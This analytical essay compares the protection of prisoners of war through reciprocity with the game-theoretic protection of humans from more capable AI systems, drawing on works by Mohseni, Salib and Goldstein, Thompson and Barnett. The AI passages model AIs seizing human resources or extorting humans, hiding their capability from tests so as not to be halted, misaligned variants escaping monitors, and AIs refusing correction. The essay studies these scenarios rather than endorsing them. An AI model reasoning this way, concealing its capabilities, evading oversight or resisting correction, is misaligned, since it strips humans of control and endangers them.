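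In the raw figures, full compliance was only slightly more common when both states had ratified the latest treaty (42% of cases) than when at least one had not (39%). After Morrow controlled for the area of law, the intensity of the war and other factors, joint ratification made each side's response to the other between 28% and 162% stronger, depending on the comparison. It also made full compliance somewhat more likely. He thinks that public acceptance of a rule leads both sides to expect enforcement. He also describes ratification as screening out governments that do not intend to comply, so part of the effect may come from which states ratify.

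Compliance was best for the rules on chemical and biological weapons, second worst for those on prisoners, and worst for those on civilians. Morrow explains this order mainly by how easily individuals can break the rules. A soldier cannot use poison gas unless his commanders supply it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner or a villager. He adds that civilians often have no means of striking back.

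He also found no regular pattern of states answering a violation in one area with violations in another. The test is weak, but it suggests that a state that holds no prisoners it could threaten may have trouble protecting its own captured soldiers by other means.

### Western and Soviet prisoners in German camps

In the Second World War, Soviet prisoners held by Germany died at a far higher rate than British and American prisoners. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War*, about 3.3 million of the 5.7 million captured Soviet soldiers died, or 57%, compared with about 8,300 of the 231,000 British and American prisoners, or 3.6%. Morrow collected similar estimates from historians for several groups.

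| Prisoners | Captor | Share who died in captivity |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Germany | around 60% |
| German | Soviet Union | 15–33% |
| American and Commonwealth | Japan | 27% |
| Japanese | Soviet Union | 10% |
| American and Commonwealth | Germany | 4% |
| German | United States and Commonwealth | under 1% |

Reciprocity fits part of this pattern. Germany and the Western Allies had all ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners, and each side held soldiers whom the other wanted back. The Soviet Union had not ratified it and treated its own captured men as traitors. German leaders also expected a quick victory in the east, which would have left the Soviets little time to retaliate.

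The timing counts against reciprocity as the main explanation. Birkbeck's *Executing Soviet POWs* records that the German high command ordered the execution of captured Soviet political officers on 6 June 1941, more than two weeks before the invasion, so Soviet treatment of German prisoners could not have provoked the order. Hitler also rejected a Soviet offer to follow the older Hague rules on prisoners if Germany did the same, according to Buidhe's *Soviet POWs*, which is a weak source because it is a Wikipedia editor's draft.

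The Holocaust Museum attributes the deaths to a deliberate policy based on racial ideology and hatred of communism. The regime saw these prisoners' deaths as a gain, so g in the inequality was very large, and the Soviet Union probably could not have threatened enough to outweigh it. Germany changed its policy somewhat in the spring of 1942, after more than two million had died, because it needed labour. Conditions remained terrible, and prisoners went on dying of hunger and overwork.

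American conduct towards Japanese prisoners also departed from strict reciprocity. Although more than a quarter of American and Commonwealth prisoners died in Japanese captivity, few Japanese died in American camps, and most of those deaths were suicides. On the battlefield, however, American troops often killed Japanese soldiers who were trying to surrender.

### Jewish soldiers in German captivity

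More than 60,000 Jewish soldiers from the American, British and French forces became prisoners of Germany, and most survived. *A 'Most Astonishing' Circumstance* examines why a regime that was murdering Jews across Europe spared these prisoners. They generally received much the same treatment as their comrades, though camp staff often segregated and harassed them, and the Germans sent 80 American Jews to a hard-labour camp at Berga.

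Most historians point to the fear of reprisals against German prisoners. According to the article, this fear probably wasn't decisive, because Hitler willingly endangered German soldiers in Soviet hands. But he may have accepted a risk in the east that he would not have accepted in the west. The reprisal theory has more trouble explaining why most of the French prisoners, who made up about 55,000 of the total, also survived. After 1940 France was a defeated country whose government was persecuting its own Jewish citizens, so it was neither strong enough nor willing to protect the prisoners.

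The article's own explanation is that German officers saw Western soldiers, including Jewish ones, as fellow members of a military profession. In the east, Hitler told the army to reject any such bond with communists. Yorai Linenberg's book on the American and British Jewish prisoners emphasizes the role of the camp staff. Schors (2025), reviewing it in *Jewish Soldiers in Nazi Captivity*, explains that Hitler issued no order about these prisoners, so the staff could keep following the Convention. Many of the staff were older men who had served in the previous war and were less influenced by Nazi ideas. Linenberg finds reciprocity only partly plausible as the reason for their restraint.

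Reciprocity may still explain some differences in how Germany treated its Western prisoners. Germany disregarded parts of the Convention in dealing with the French, whose state could not respond, and followed it more closely with the British and Americans. According to the article, strategic considerations may also have helped keep both sides complying with the Convention once they had begun to apply it.

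### Why the law forbids reprisals

Retaliation protects prisoners by threatening other prisoners, who have usually done nothing wrong. The threat may also concern events that no prisoner can control. Japan's Enemy Airmen Act of 1942 made air raids on Japan punishable by death, partly in the hope of deterring further raids. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce the surrender, officers at Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen under this law, although the killings could no longer deter anything.

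The 1929 Convention already prohibited reprisals against prisoners, so both sides acted illegally when they bound prisoners after Dieppe. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 repeat the ban for prisoners and extend it to the wounded, the shipwrecked and civilians in enemy hands. They also require states to respect the rules "in all circumstances".

Treaty law in general is more reciprocal than the rules protecting prisoners. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a serious breach by one party can entitle another to suspend or end the treaty. Article 60(5) exempts provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals. A prisoner therefore keeps his legal protection even if his government murders the prisoners it holds.

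If every state obeyed these bans, a captor would not have to fear retaliation in kind and would need other reasons to behave well, such as fear of war crimes trials, its own voters or a loss of reputation among other states. The Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* argues that reciprocity still helps states to comply in practice, although it is no longer a formal legal principle. Peeler's doctoral dissertation on the Geneva Conventions shows that some reciprocity also remains in the law. For example, the 1949 conventions bind a member towards a non-member only if the non-member accepts and applies them.

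### When nobody can retaliate

Morrow lists sixteen cases in which one side complied fully while the other's record was poor or worse. In most, the side that complied could not retaliate in kind or did not deploy the forces to do so. Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond when Italy bombed its civilians, and North Korea could do little about the bombing of its cities. Five of the cases concern the wounded, in which the compliant side seems to have chosen restraint. Morrow concludes that such restraint despite frequent major violations is rare.

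States also tend to break rules early when the victim cannot respond equally. Japan began using poison gas extensively in 1937 against China, which had none. In 1914 France interned 45,000 German and Austrian civilians, when far fewer French citizens were within reach of Germany and Austria-Hungary. In Morrow's data, however, the overall balance of power had little effect on compliance, and most of that effect disappeared when both sides had ratified the treaty. A weak state may therefore be fairly safe if it can still do damage in the area a rule covers. These results cover only wars between states, so they show little about rebels and others who have no state behind them.

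A sponsor can also lose the power to retaliate, as Germany did when it surrendered in May 1945. According to Tufts University's *Soviet Union*, thousands of German prisoners died in American stockades and French work camps, and the last of those held by the Soviets returned in 1956. But the Allies released about five million almost immediately. Without a sponsor, a prisoner's fate depended largely on who held him and what they wanted from him.

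The families of the French Jewish prisoners of war had no state that could retaliate on their behalf either, and they lacked whatever protection a uniform gave. Many of these relatives died in the Holocaust, while the soldiers survived in camps inside Germany.

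## Trade between humans and AI systems that need them less and less

A prisoner of war needs a sponsor because he has nothing of his own to withhold. Someone who does useful work for a stronger party is in a better position because she can stop working. Her protection lasts as long as her work is worth more to the stronger party than what it could gain by doing without her. Some economists and legal scholars hope that trade will protect humans from far more capable AI systems in the same way.

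Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubted that reciprocity between humans and AIs would last. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that AIs would have reason to reciprocate only while humans could still benefit them. In the farmers' inequality, w ≥ c/b, the value of the weaker party's help, b, falls as AIs need humans less. Once b is less than c, no chance of future dealings, w, is high enough to satisfy the inequality.

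### Why a better worker still hires a worse one

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. In the version he later republished on his blog Noahpinion, his example is a medical appointment. An AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor only $200. But the computing power that runs the AI doctor could produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human. She has a comparative advantage in medicine because she gives up less than the AI does by practising it.

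The argument needs some limit on AI that does not apply to people. Computing power is such a limit because it is always finite and people don't run on it, but energy is not, because both AI and people need it. Smith concedes that if energy were all it took to make more computing power, starving people to run more AI could be profitable. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the land and labour used to keep them had become more valuable for other purposes.

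Smith expects governments to prevent this, and in the republished version he calls for limits on the energy and land that data centres can use. He also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, so his argument is mainly about wages in an economy that humans still control. Even in that economy, comparative advantage ensures only that a person has something to offer, and she may not earn enough from it to live on.

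### Contracts instead of a truce

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that have their own goals and some power to resist. Under present law an AI is property, and its owner may switch it off or retrain it. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has reason to resist, and humans who expect resistance have reason to act first. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

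A treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side destroyed the other. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. If each side gains 3 from every exchange, after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

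They think this would work better than simply giving AIs a right not to be deleted. Such a right takes from humans whatever it gives to AIs, so an AI has reason to doubt that humans will keep respecting the right. Trade benefits both sides, so both have a reason to keep trading.

In the figure of 1,667, a future exchange counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would in general only increase the number of exchanges required, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If the chance of another exchange is always w, trade is worth a total of 3/(1 − w), which is at least 5,000 only when w is at least 0.9994. If trade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending after each exchange, it is worth 3,000, and attacking is better from the start.

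A decline in what humans have to offer has a similar effect. Suppose trade would go on forever, but the AI's gain from each exchange is 0.05% smaller than from the one before. Trade is worth 6,000 to the AI at first, so it has reason to keep the peace. After 365 exchanges, the remaining trade is worth less than 5,000, and the AI does better by attacking. Humans who can foresee this have a reason to attack before then.

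Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to grow, and argue that comparative advantage may keep humans useful long after AIs surpass them at everything. They compare humans to the small fish that can feed safely inside predators' mouths because they clean the predators' teeth. But they make an exception for the most capable AIs, which could reliably overpower humanity. Such systems "may simply not need anything from humans", and would risk nothing by attacking.

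### What bargaining guarantees

In the preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether even a peaceful bargain would leave humans better off than they were before AI. The answer depends on the difference between each party's disagreement point and its no-interaction baseline, which is what it would have if the other party did not exist.

Suppose a farmer harvests 100 sacks a year until a powerful newcomer settles upstream. If they cannot agree, she will divert the stream and he will harvest 50, so he will accept an agreement that leaves him 60. The agreement is peaceful and both prefer it to having none, but he is 40 sacks worse off than before she came. Bargaining guarantees him only his disagreement point, the 50 sacks he would harvest without an agreement, and not his baseline of 100.

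In Mohseni's model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Humans receive a share x, which is worth 1 − e^(−sx) to them, where s is the productivity of the resources humans hold. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1, so their baseline is 0.63. AI raises s, and the share that then restores the baseline is called x_h. At s = 4, x_h is a quarter.

The AI produces output equal to its capability, κ, for each unit of resources it keeps, as long as humans get at least x̄, the share that sustains their labour and institutions. If humans get less than x̄, its output falls to a fraction θ of that amount. So θ measures the AI's independence from humans, from 0 (it produces nothing without them) to 1 (it does not need them). Its alignment, α, is the weight it puts on the human payoff, and it puts the remaining 1 − α on its own output.

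An AI with no concern for humans (α = 0) could keep everything and produce κθ alone. If it gives humans enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x). Paying them is worthwhile only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so x must be below 1 − θ. But x must also be above x_h for humans to be better off than before AI, and at least x̄ for their work to continue. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

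θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

When x_h is 0.25 and x̄ is no larger than that, exchange can benefit both sides only if θ is below 0.75. The AI's capability does not affect this condition because it multiplies what the AI could produce alone and what it produces with human help by the same factor. The table sets x̄ at 0.05.

| AI's independence (θ) | Limit on the share it would give humans | Human payoff at that limit (0.63 before AI) |
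|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

These are the most humans could get. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them much less. If humans would lose half their baseline in a breakdown, they would accept about a tenth of the resources and a payoff of 0.32, even from an AI that could produce nothing without them. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. The condition on θ held in 62% of them, but exchange left both sides better off in only 37%, and the AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

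In this model, Smith's argument is that θ stays below 1 because humans always add something. Mohseni replies that what humans add, 1 − θ, must be worth more than the share they need. If several AIs compete for human partners, they may bid the human share up, but not above 1 − θ.

Humans can also protect themselves by threatening damage. Let γ be the loss they could inflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce at full productivity with all the resources. With x̄ still small, the AI will accept a share that restores the human baseline if x_h is less than 1 − θ + γ. At θ = 0.9, γ must be above 0.15. If humans can destroy 3 units of output, γ is 0.3 when κ is 10 but 0.03 when κ is 100, so the same threat stops protecting them as the AI improves. An AI that yields only to threats would be better off without humans, so Mohseni does not count the relationship as mutually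 beneficial.

### How much an AI would have to care

At θ = 1 humans have nothing to trade, so without a threat they can stay above their baseline only if the AI cares about them. Leaving them the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of its own output and gives humans 0.63. For both to be above their baselines, α must be greater than

κx_h/(κx_h + 0.63).

With x_h = 0.25, this lower bound is about 0.80 for κ = 10 and 0.98 for κ = 100. These values depend on the units used to measure the AI's output. With units ten times as large, the same AI would have a κ of 10 instead of 100, and the bound would be 0.80 instead of 0.98. Mohseni therefore relies on how the bound changes. In any fixed units, it approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as κx_h grows.

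This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to that unit's worth to humans at their baseline. Mohseni also solved the model assuming that the value of the AI's output does not grow with its capability. In that version, no combination required an α of 0.9 or more, compared with about 42% of combinations in the original.

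Economic growth could also make the premise false. If the same progress that raised κ from 10 to 100 raised s from 4 to 40, humans would need only a fortieth of the resources, and the bound would stay at 0.80. Exchange could also benefit both sides until θ reached 0.975, provided that x̄ fell as well. Mohseni answers that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only so far, while an open-ended goal can use any amount of resources. That is reasonable if the AI's goal is open-ended, but nobody has shown that future systems will have such goals. Growth also reduces the resources needed to support humans, but it doesn't give an AI with α = 0 a reason to support them.

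Mohseni also assumes, without proof, that θ rises with capability. Robots that could build and power computers without human help would raise θ. But economies might keep creating new tasks for people, in which case the AI might continue to depend on humans.

### Which humans have something to withhold

Kavka's problem of group egoism can also arise with AI. In Mohseni's model, if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, it buys from the cheapest, and the groups undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A group keeps its leverage only if the AI cannot buy elsewhere, for instance if the group controls the supply of chips or has joined with every other supplier.

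In one worked case, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until θ passes 0.92, while the rest of the population already needs alignment of α = 0.81 when θ is 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni gives the rest less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they had the elite's values for those two parameters, they too would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. Workers who deal with an AI individually lose their only leverage over it, although dealing individually with the strong may have helped the women in Hume's example.

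While humans still have leverage, they might use it to halt the development of more capable AI. In Mohseni's two-period version of the model, they do this whenever the later bargain would leave them worse off than the present one. Halting can leave both sides worse off than if the AI continued to develop and gave humans a good share of the proceeds. But the AI cannot credibly promise that share, because it will be strong enough to refuse by the time it has to deliver.

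Salib and Goldstein describe the same danger, that the side losing power will attack while it still can. They argue that trade avoids it because both sides gain. Mohseni's result suggests that mutual gain is not enough, since trade can create a great deal of value without assuring the weaker side that it will receive its share later.

Humans would also have to recognise when they were about to lose their leverage. A highly capable AI that expects humans to halt it has reason to hide its capability, whether it is misaligned or is aligned and wants to continue. If hiding takes little effort and tests seldom detect it, the tests no longer give humans the warning they need.

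### Sanctions against AI systems that keep more

AI developers copy, modify and retire their systems, so humans will probably face many variants. Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves humans a share x_a, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing and so grows faster. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

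σq < x_a.

Suppose aligned variants leave humans a quarter of the resources and a detected misaligned variant loses half of what it has. If monitors catch 60% of misaligned variants, their expected loss is 0.30, which is more than the 0.25 that aligned variants give up, so the misaligned variants die out. If monitors catch only 40%, the expected loss is 0.20 and the misaligned variants take over. The more generous the aligned variants are, the heavier the sanctions have to be. Sanctions include being retired by a developer and losing customers, so ordinary commercial selection could impose some of them.

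If the monitors are AIs from the same population, some of them will be misaligned, and detection will get worse as misalignment spreads. If the detection rate is 60% when every monitor is aligned, misaligned variants disappear when they make up less than one-sixth of the population and take over when they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

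A single generous AI cannot make up for others that give too little. Every AI that cares about humans benefits when another AI provides for them, so each would rather leave the giving to others. Those that give less also grow faster.

Laws might also protect humans, but someone has to enforce them. If humans can still enforce them, they have not lost their leverage, and if only AIs can, the result depends on what those AIs care about. AI systems might police one another's treatment of humans, as the farmers did with the old man's water, but Mohseni's variants do not reward or punish one another for how they treat humans, except through the monitors.

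### When a much stronger agent spares its subjects

Conquerors have often spared people who could not resist them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies the economics of bandits and autocrats to an AI that cares nothing for humans but wants the zinc they produce. Even if humans cannot punish the AI, they may be able to move to a rival AI's territory, so it takes less from them to keep them from leaving.

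Even if humans have nowhere to go, a single dominant AI has reason to tax them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything stop producing. Suppose the AI can either seize 10 now and 2 in every later round, or collect a tax of 6 in every round. Taxing is at least as good for the AI if it values each round at least half as much as the one before (δ ≥ 0.5). Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it can be backed up and may last indefinitely.

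Even an AI with only one chance to take from humans cannot steal zinc that they have not yet produced. Humans can refuse to produce more than they need for themselves unless the AI pays in advance. If the zinc is worth 4 to the AI and its best alternative is worth 3, the AI will pay as long as it values a payoff one period later at least 75% as much as the same payoff now.

This restraint is in one respect more secure than the providers' support for the vulnerable, because the providers could all gain if they dropped that support together. If AIs agreed to stop competing for human subjects, they could take more from the humans but would still have reason to leave them enough to keep working.

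An AI might spare humans and still leave them badly off. Thompson accepts that the dominant AI might enslave humans, and would then give them food, medical care and education only as far as this increased their output. These people could be far below Mohseni's baseline. An AI that can seize zinc might also be able to force people to produce it, in which case refusing would not help them.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is impatient. But this assumes that the humans' output remains worth having. Suppose the AI could use their land and energy itself and get 7 a round instead of the 6 it collects in tax, after a single outlay of 8 to remove them. The AI does better by removing them when δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 8, which means when δ is above 0.89. Patience, which made taxation attractive to the AI, now makes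 removal attractive. Payment in advance also ends if human zinc becomes less valuable. Once the zinc is worth no more than the alternative, the AI ignores the humans, who then live at subsistence level.

### An AI that wants nothing humans have

Humans may not fare so badly if AI systems ignore them. Matthew Barnett argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that an AI has less reason to harm humans once it no longer needs them. It may want to control people while it depends on their labour, but can leave them alone once it can do all the work itself.

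Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans, humans keep what they had before AI even if bargaining fails. The old man's case is different because his neighbours wanted his well. The AI might likewise want human land or energy, even if it has no use for human work. It could get them without attacking anyone, for example by outbidding people for the power they heat their homes with, as Smith feared.

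A self-sufficient AI could also do harm through pollution or other side effects. Thompson suggests that humans could pay the AI to limit such damage, and that the greater the damage, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But a fully self-sufficient AI might not want anything humans had.

People may also care about being able to correct the AI, not only about what they consume. Mohseni adds this to the model for an AI whose goals are bounded, with a weight c on control. If no amount of consumption makes up for losing all control, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, humans stay above their baseline only if

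α ≥ ρg/(ρg + c),

where ρ is the chance that they would correct the AI if they had full control and g, between 0 and 1, is how far it has achieved its goal. With c = 0.5 and g = 1, the AI needs an α of 0.5 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.67 if correction is certain. The requirement does not grow with capability, but it rises as oversight improves, because the AI then has more to lose by accepting it. An AI that left people all their land and energy but refused every correction would have done nothing that Barnett's argument rules out, and on this measure they would still be worse off than before.

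## A proposed norm among successive generations of AI systems

Barnett relies partly on AIs having no use for what humans own, but he also thinks that AIs may come to reject harming weaker agents, because each of them will one day be weaker than newer AIs. If this norm covered everyone who is weak, it would protect humans even after they had nothing left to trade and no way to retaliate.

Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, imagines a society in which AIs own property and work for wages, while humans live on their capital and welfare payments. The AIs do not share human goals, but he gives several reasons why they would leave the humans' wealth alone. They would inherit human laws and customs, and they would want a stable legal system for their long-term plans. They would also "get old" as newer AIs made them obsolete, so they would not want AIs to make a practice of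 robbing the old.

Barnett returned to the idea that December, in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had suggested that AIs with no concern for humans could all gain by agreeing to wipe them out and take their property. Barnett replied that people have norms against harming the elderly partly because they expect to become elderly themselves, and that AIs may likewise develop norms against harming "less capable agents". This version covers every kind of harm, not only theft. He gave it as one reason AIs might treat humans better than humans treat wild animals. He also mentioned that humans can negotiate and make agreements, and that they might enhance their own abilities.

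### The argument step by step

Barnett does not set the argument out formally, but it needs premises like these:

1. Newer AIs will keep overtaking older ones, so every AI can expect to become weaker than others that could harm it.
2. An AI that others have overtaken will still exist and will still have something to lose.
3. If AIs harm weaker agents now, newer AIs will be more likely to harm them later.
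4. Newer AIs will put humans and outdated AIs in the same class, so that harming humans sets a precedent for harming outdated AIs.
5. The added risk outweighs what AIs would gain by harming humans.

If all of these hold, and AIs plan far enough ahead, each generation has a selfish reason to leave humans alone. Humans don't have to give anything back, because an AI that spares them gets its return from newer AIs, much as a worker who feeds the old is later fed by the next generation. The threat of punishment can also be credible, because a newer AI can keep what it takes from its predecessors as punishment for robbing humans.

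The norm is in one respect easier to enforce than a family pension, because violations are easier to detect. A daughter may not know how her mother treated her grandmother, but newer AIs would almost certainly notice if their predecessors had seized all human property.

### How much the precedent must matter

Suppose a coalition of AIs could gain 10 by seizing human property, and would lose 40 if newer AIs later seized its own. Let r₀ be the chance of that loss if the coalition leaves humans alone, and r₁ the chance if it robs them. Restraint is at least as good when

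40(r₁ − r₀) ≥ 10, which simplifies to r₁ − r₀ ≥ 0.25.

Robbing humans must therefore raise the coalition's own later risk by at least 25 percentage points.

| Later risk if it spares humans | Later risk if it robs humans | Expected loss added by robbing | Net gain from robbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 12 | −2 |
| 40% | 65% | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 70% | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 100% | 8 | 2 |

The coalition in the last row faces the greatest risk from newer AIs, yet it does better by robbing humans because it will probably lose its property anyway. If the risk of that loss is above 75% whatever the coalition does, no precedent can deter it. A coalition that is sure newer AIs will spare it also has no reason for restraint. For Barnett's argument to work, AIs must therefore not only expect to become weak but also believe that their own conduct will make a large difference to how newer AIs treat them.

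Delay weakens the deterrent. If the coalition expects newer AIs to overtake it in five years, and values each year at 90% of the one before, the loss of 40 counts as only about 24 today. Robbing humans must then raise the risk of that loss by 42 percentage points to be deterred. Fast turnover helps the norm in this respect, because an AI that will be obsolete next year discounts the loss less.

An AI could also spend its property while it is still strong. Barnett's example is an AI that works for wages to buy paperclips, which are all it wants. If it spends 30 of its 40 before newer AIs arrive, and they leave its paperclips alone, it has only 10 left to lose. The risk of losing that 10 would deter it from robbing humans only if robbing them raised the risk from 0% to 100%.

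The result depends just as much on how much an AI would gain from a takeover. A commenter called harfe imagined an AI that could make 10²² paperclips by taking over the world but only 10¹⁸ by lawful trade. It would attempt a takeover even with a 10% chance of success, and anything newer AIs could later take from it would be negligible by comparison. Barnett replied that he saw no reason to expect such a gap, because using force takes substantial resources even for the strong. The United States, for instance, seems to do better by trading with small nations for their resources than it would by invading them.

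The coalition might also gain very little from robbing humans. In the December thread, Barnett compared humans in a distant AI economy to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never stand in the way of other people's plans. If human property were worth 1 to the coalition instead of 10, robbery would stop being worthwhile if it raised the coalition's risk by only 2.5 points. The norm is therefore most plausible when humans own little that AIs want and AIs have a lot of their own property to lose.

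### A single thief and a coalition

Marcel D, commenting under Barnett's March post, objected that the argument from precedent left out what economists know about collective action. If an AI can get away with stealing, and the norm will break only after many thefts, its own theft hardly affects the norm. Suppose stealing 1 from a human raises the AI's own later risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, for an expected loss of 0.004. If the AI also expects others to steal until the norm collapses, it does better to take its share before they do.

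Barnett replied that Marcel D was describing ordinary theft, which laws would deter, while he himself meant collective expropriation, as when a society decides to take all the wealth of people over 90. His post now says that AIs would have reason not to "collectively" expropriate the old, but Marcel D and another commenter quoted the sentence without that word, so Barnett apparently added it later. Marcel D still thought that the original version relied on norms to prevent theft, and doubted that such norms would influence even a moderately rational agent.

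Barnett's answer works if the AIs decide jointly, for instance by voting. An AI's vote matters only when it is decisive, and then it determines both whether the coalition robs humans and what precedent is set. But AIs could also take human property piece by piece. One might lobby for a tax that falls mostly on humans, and another for a cut in their welfare payments. Each change would benefit the AIs that proposed it and weaken the norm only slightly, so Marcel D's objection would apply again. Byrnes mentions lobbying and capturing regulators among the things AIs might do if they behaved like today's corporations.

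### Agents that do not care about norms

Byrnes made a deeper objection in reply to Barnett's December comment. He thinks that nearly all people have an innate desire to do what looks good to those they respect, though the norms they follow depend on culture. He estimates that about 1% of people lack this desire. The other 99% will shame and punish those who break a norm, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off, and this can keep almost any norm stable.

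Byrnes argues that if 99% of AIs lacked this desire, it would be misleading to talk about norms. There would only be rules imposed by force, and the enforcers might break them too. A broad coalition might also switch together to new rules that made all its members better off.

Barnett had already argued that most social behaviour comes from cultural evolution. In his view, people adopted property rights and contracts because these helped them cooperate, and came to care about them afterwards. He expects rational AIs with similar problems to acquire similar motives. But he accepts that if deception reliably benefited deceivers, people would copy them until it became normal, as he thinks has happened with students who use ChatGPT to cheat. By the same reasoning, AIs that cared about a norm might stop caring when it no longer benefited them.

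The argument about newer AIs appeals to self-interest, so it doesn't depend on who is right about human nature. But it must explain why a coalition would not change the rules. AIs that abolished every protection for the weak and then asked newer AIs to spare them would struggle to persuade them, as would workers who stopped supporting the old and then asked younger workers to fund a new pension scheme.

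However, a coalition could keep the protection for outdated AIs and drop it for humans. Newer AIs would have the same reason as before to support the norm, because they would still want protection once others overtook them. They would also no longer have to leave land or energy for humans. Every generation of AIs would do at least as well as under the broader norm, just as the providers in the mutual aid scheme all did better when they covered only one another.

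Byrnes thinks that negotiation would not save humans from such a coalition. The AIs could threaten war and demand payment for keeping the peace. As war became less risky for them and humans had less to offer, the terms would get worse, until the AIs offered humans a painless death in exchange for not resisting. Barnett replied that extortion was possible, but that trade with AIs would create so much wealth that humans would still be better off than if AIs had never existed. In Mohseni's model, which makes the same comparison, humans are better off only while AIs still depend on them or care about them enough.

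### Whether humans and outdated AIs belong to one class

When a coalition robs humans, newer AIs might conclude that the strong may rob the weak, or only that AIs may rob humans. Suppose that the broad reading would raise the coalition's own later risk by 30 points, which amounts to an expected loss of 12, and the narrow one by only 2 points, or 0.8. If s is the chance that newer AIs adopt the broad reading, restraint is at least as good when

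12s + 0.8(1 − s) ≥ 10, which means that s must be at least 0.82.

If human property were worth only 1 to the coalition, s would only need to be 0.02. So AIs that want very little from humans need only suspect that their successors will see humans and outdated AIs as one class, but AIs that want a lot must be fairly sure of it.

People's treatment of animals suggests that agents do not always draw the class they protect broadly. Everyone who lives long enough becomes frail, which may give people a reason to protect the frail, but they protect frail people while still raising pigs in factory farms. Commenting on Barnett's March post, alexherwix cited farm animals to argue that peaceful trade works badly between species with different needs. Dogs and cats have done better, but only by adapting closely to what humans want.

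Barnett replied that animals share no legal system or culture with humans and cannot make contracts with them. He added that anyone who explains people's treatment of animals by power alone must also explain why the strong do not regularly rob retired people or small nations. His reply gives a good reason to expect AIs to treat humans differently from pigs. But the protection would come from humans' ability to take part in law and trade, and the AIs' fear of becoming obsolete would add little. Retired people are also an imperfect comparison, since many vote and have children who would object if someone robbed them.

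The ability to trade has not always been enough to protect the weaker party. Maxwell Tabarrok, who agreed with most of Barnett's post, pointed to the Europeans who reached the Americas in the sixteenth century. They could have bought large areas of land with small amounts of manufactured goods, but they often took it by conquest. He suggested that a shared language and AI tools might make trade easier between humans and AIs. People who profit from leaving others out of a protected class may still draw its boundary to suit themselves, as Hume noticed of the Europeans in America, and AIs might do the same with humans.

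AIs could still end up with a norm that protects humans as well as older AIs, for practical reasons. A law against taking property is simpler if courts do not have to ask what kind of being the owner is, and an exception for human owners might make other owners nervous. If some humans upload their minds to computers, as Barnett suggests they might, it would become harder to distinguish humans from outdated AIs. A very advanced AI might also see little difference between a human and an AI from many generations earlier.

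The protected class could also be narrower than Barnett's argument assumes, even among AIs. The newest AI from one company might spare its own predecessors, whose goals and training it partly shares, and take what it liked from the older AIs of a rival. Humans would then be even less likely to be protected.

### AIs that shape their own successors

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that AIs may not have to fear newer AIs for long. In a comment on Barnett's March post, he predicted that someone would eventually solve the technical problem of alignment. An AI could then build successors that shared its values, without worrying that they would rob it. It might also become its own successor by adding to its neural network, training for longer and checking whether it still approved of the result. Greenblatt therefore expects that some generation will be the last to worry about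 expropriation, probably either humans or the first AIs to gain substantial power.

Barnett replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He wrote that his own values have drifted over the years and that even his brain today is slightly misaligned with his brain yesterday. He argued that builders at every level of capability will have to choose between more safety work and a useful product, so every generation will have something to fear from the next. Greenblatt agreed that alignment is a matter of degree, but guessed that the share of value lost to misalignment would shrink quickly with each generation, though he said this was by no means obvious.

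The norm could fail long before alignment was perfect. Suppose that better alignment halves what each generation would lose to its successors, from 40 to 20 to 10, while the gain from robbing humans stays at 10. To deter the first generation, robbing humans must raise its risk of that loss by 25 percentage points. The increase must be 50 points for the second generation and 100 for the third, which means going from no risk to certainty. Later generations could not be deterred. Barnett is probably right that some misalignment will always remain, but his argument works only if enough remains to make newer AIs dangerous to older ones.

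If humans know that some generation of AIs will no longer fear its successors, they have the same problem as pensioners whose scheme has a known end. That generation will have no selfish reason to spare humans, whatever earlier AIs did. A coalition of AIs strong enough to seize all human property might also be able to decide which AIs are built next, and so have no need to fear its successors.

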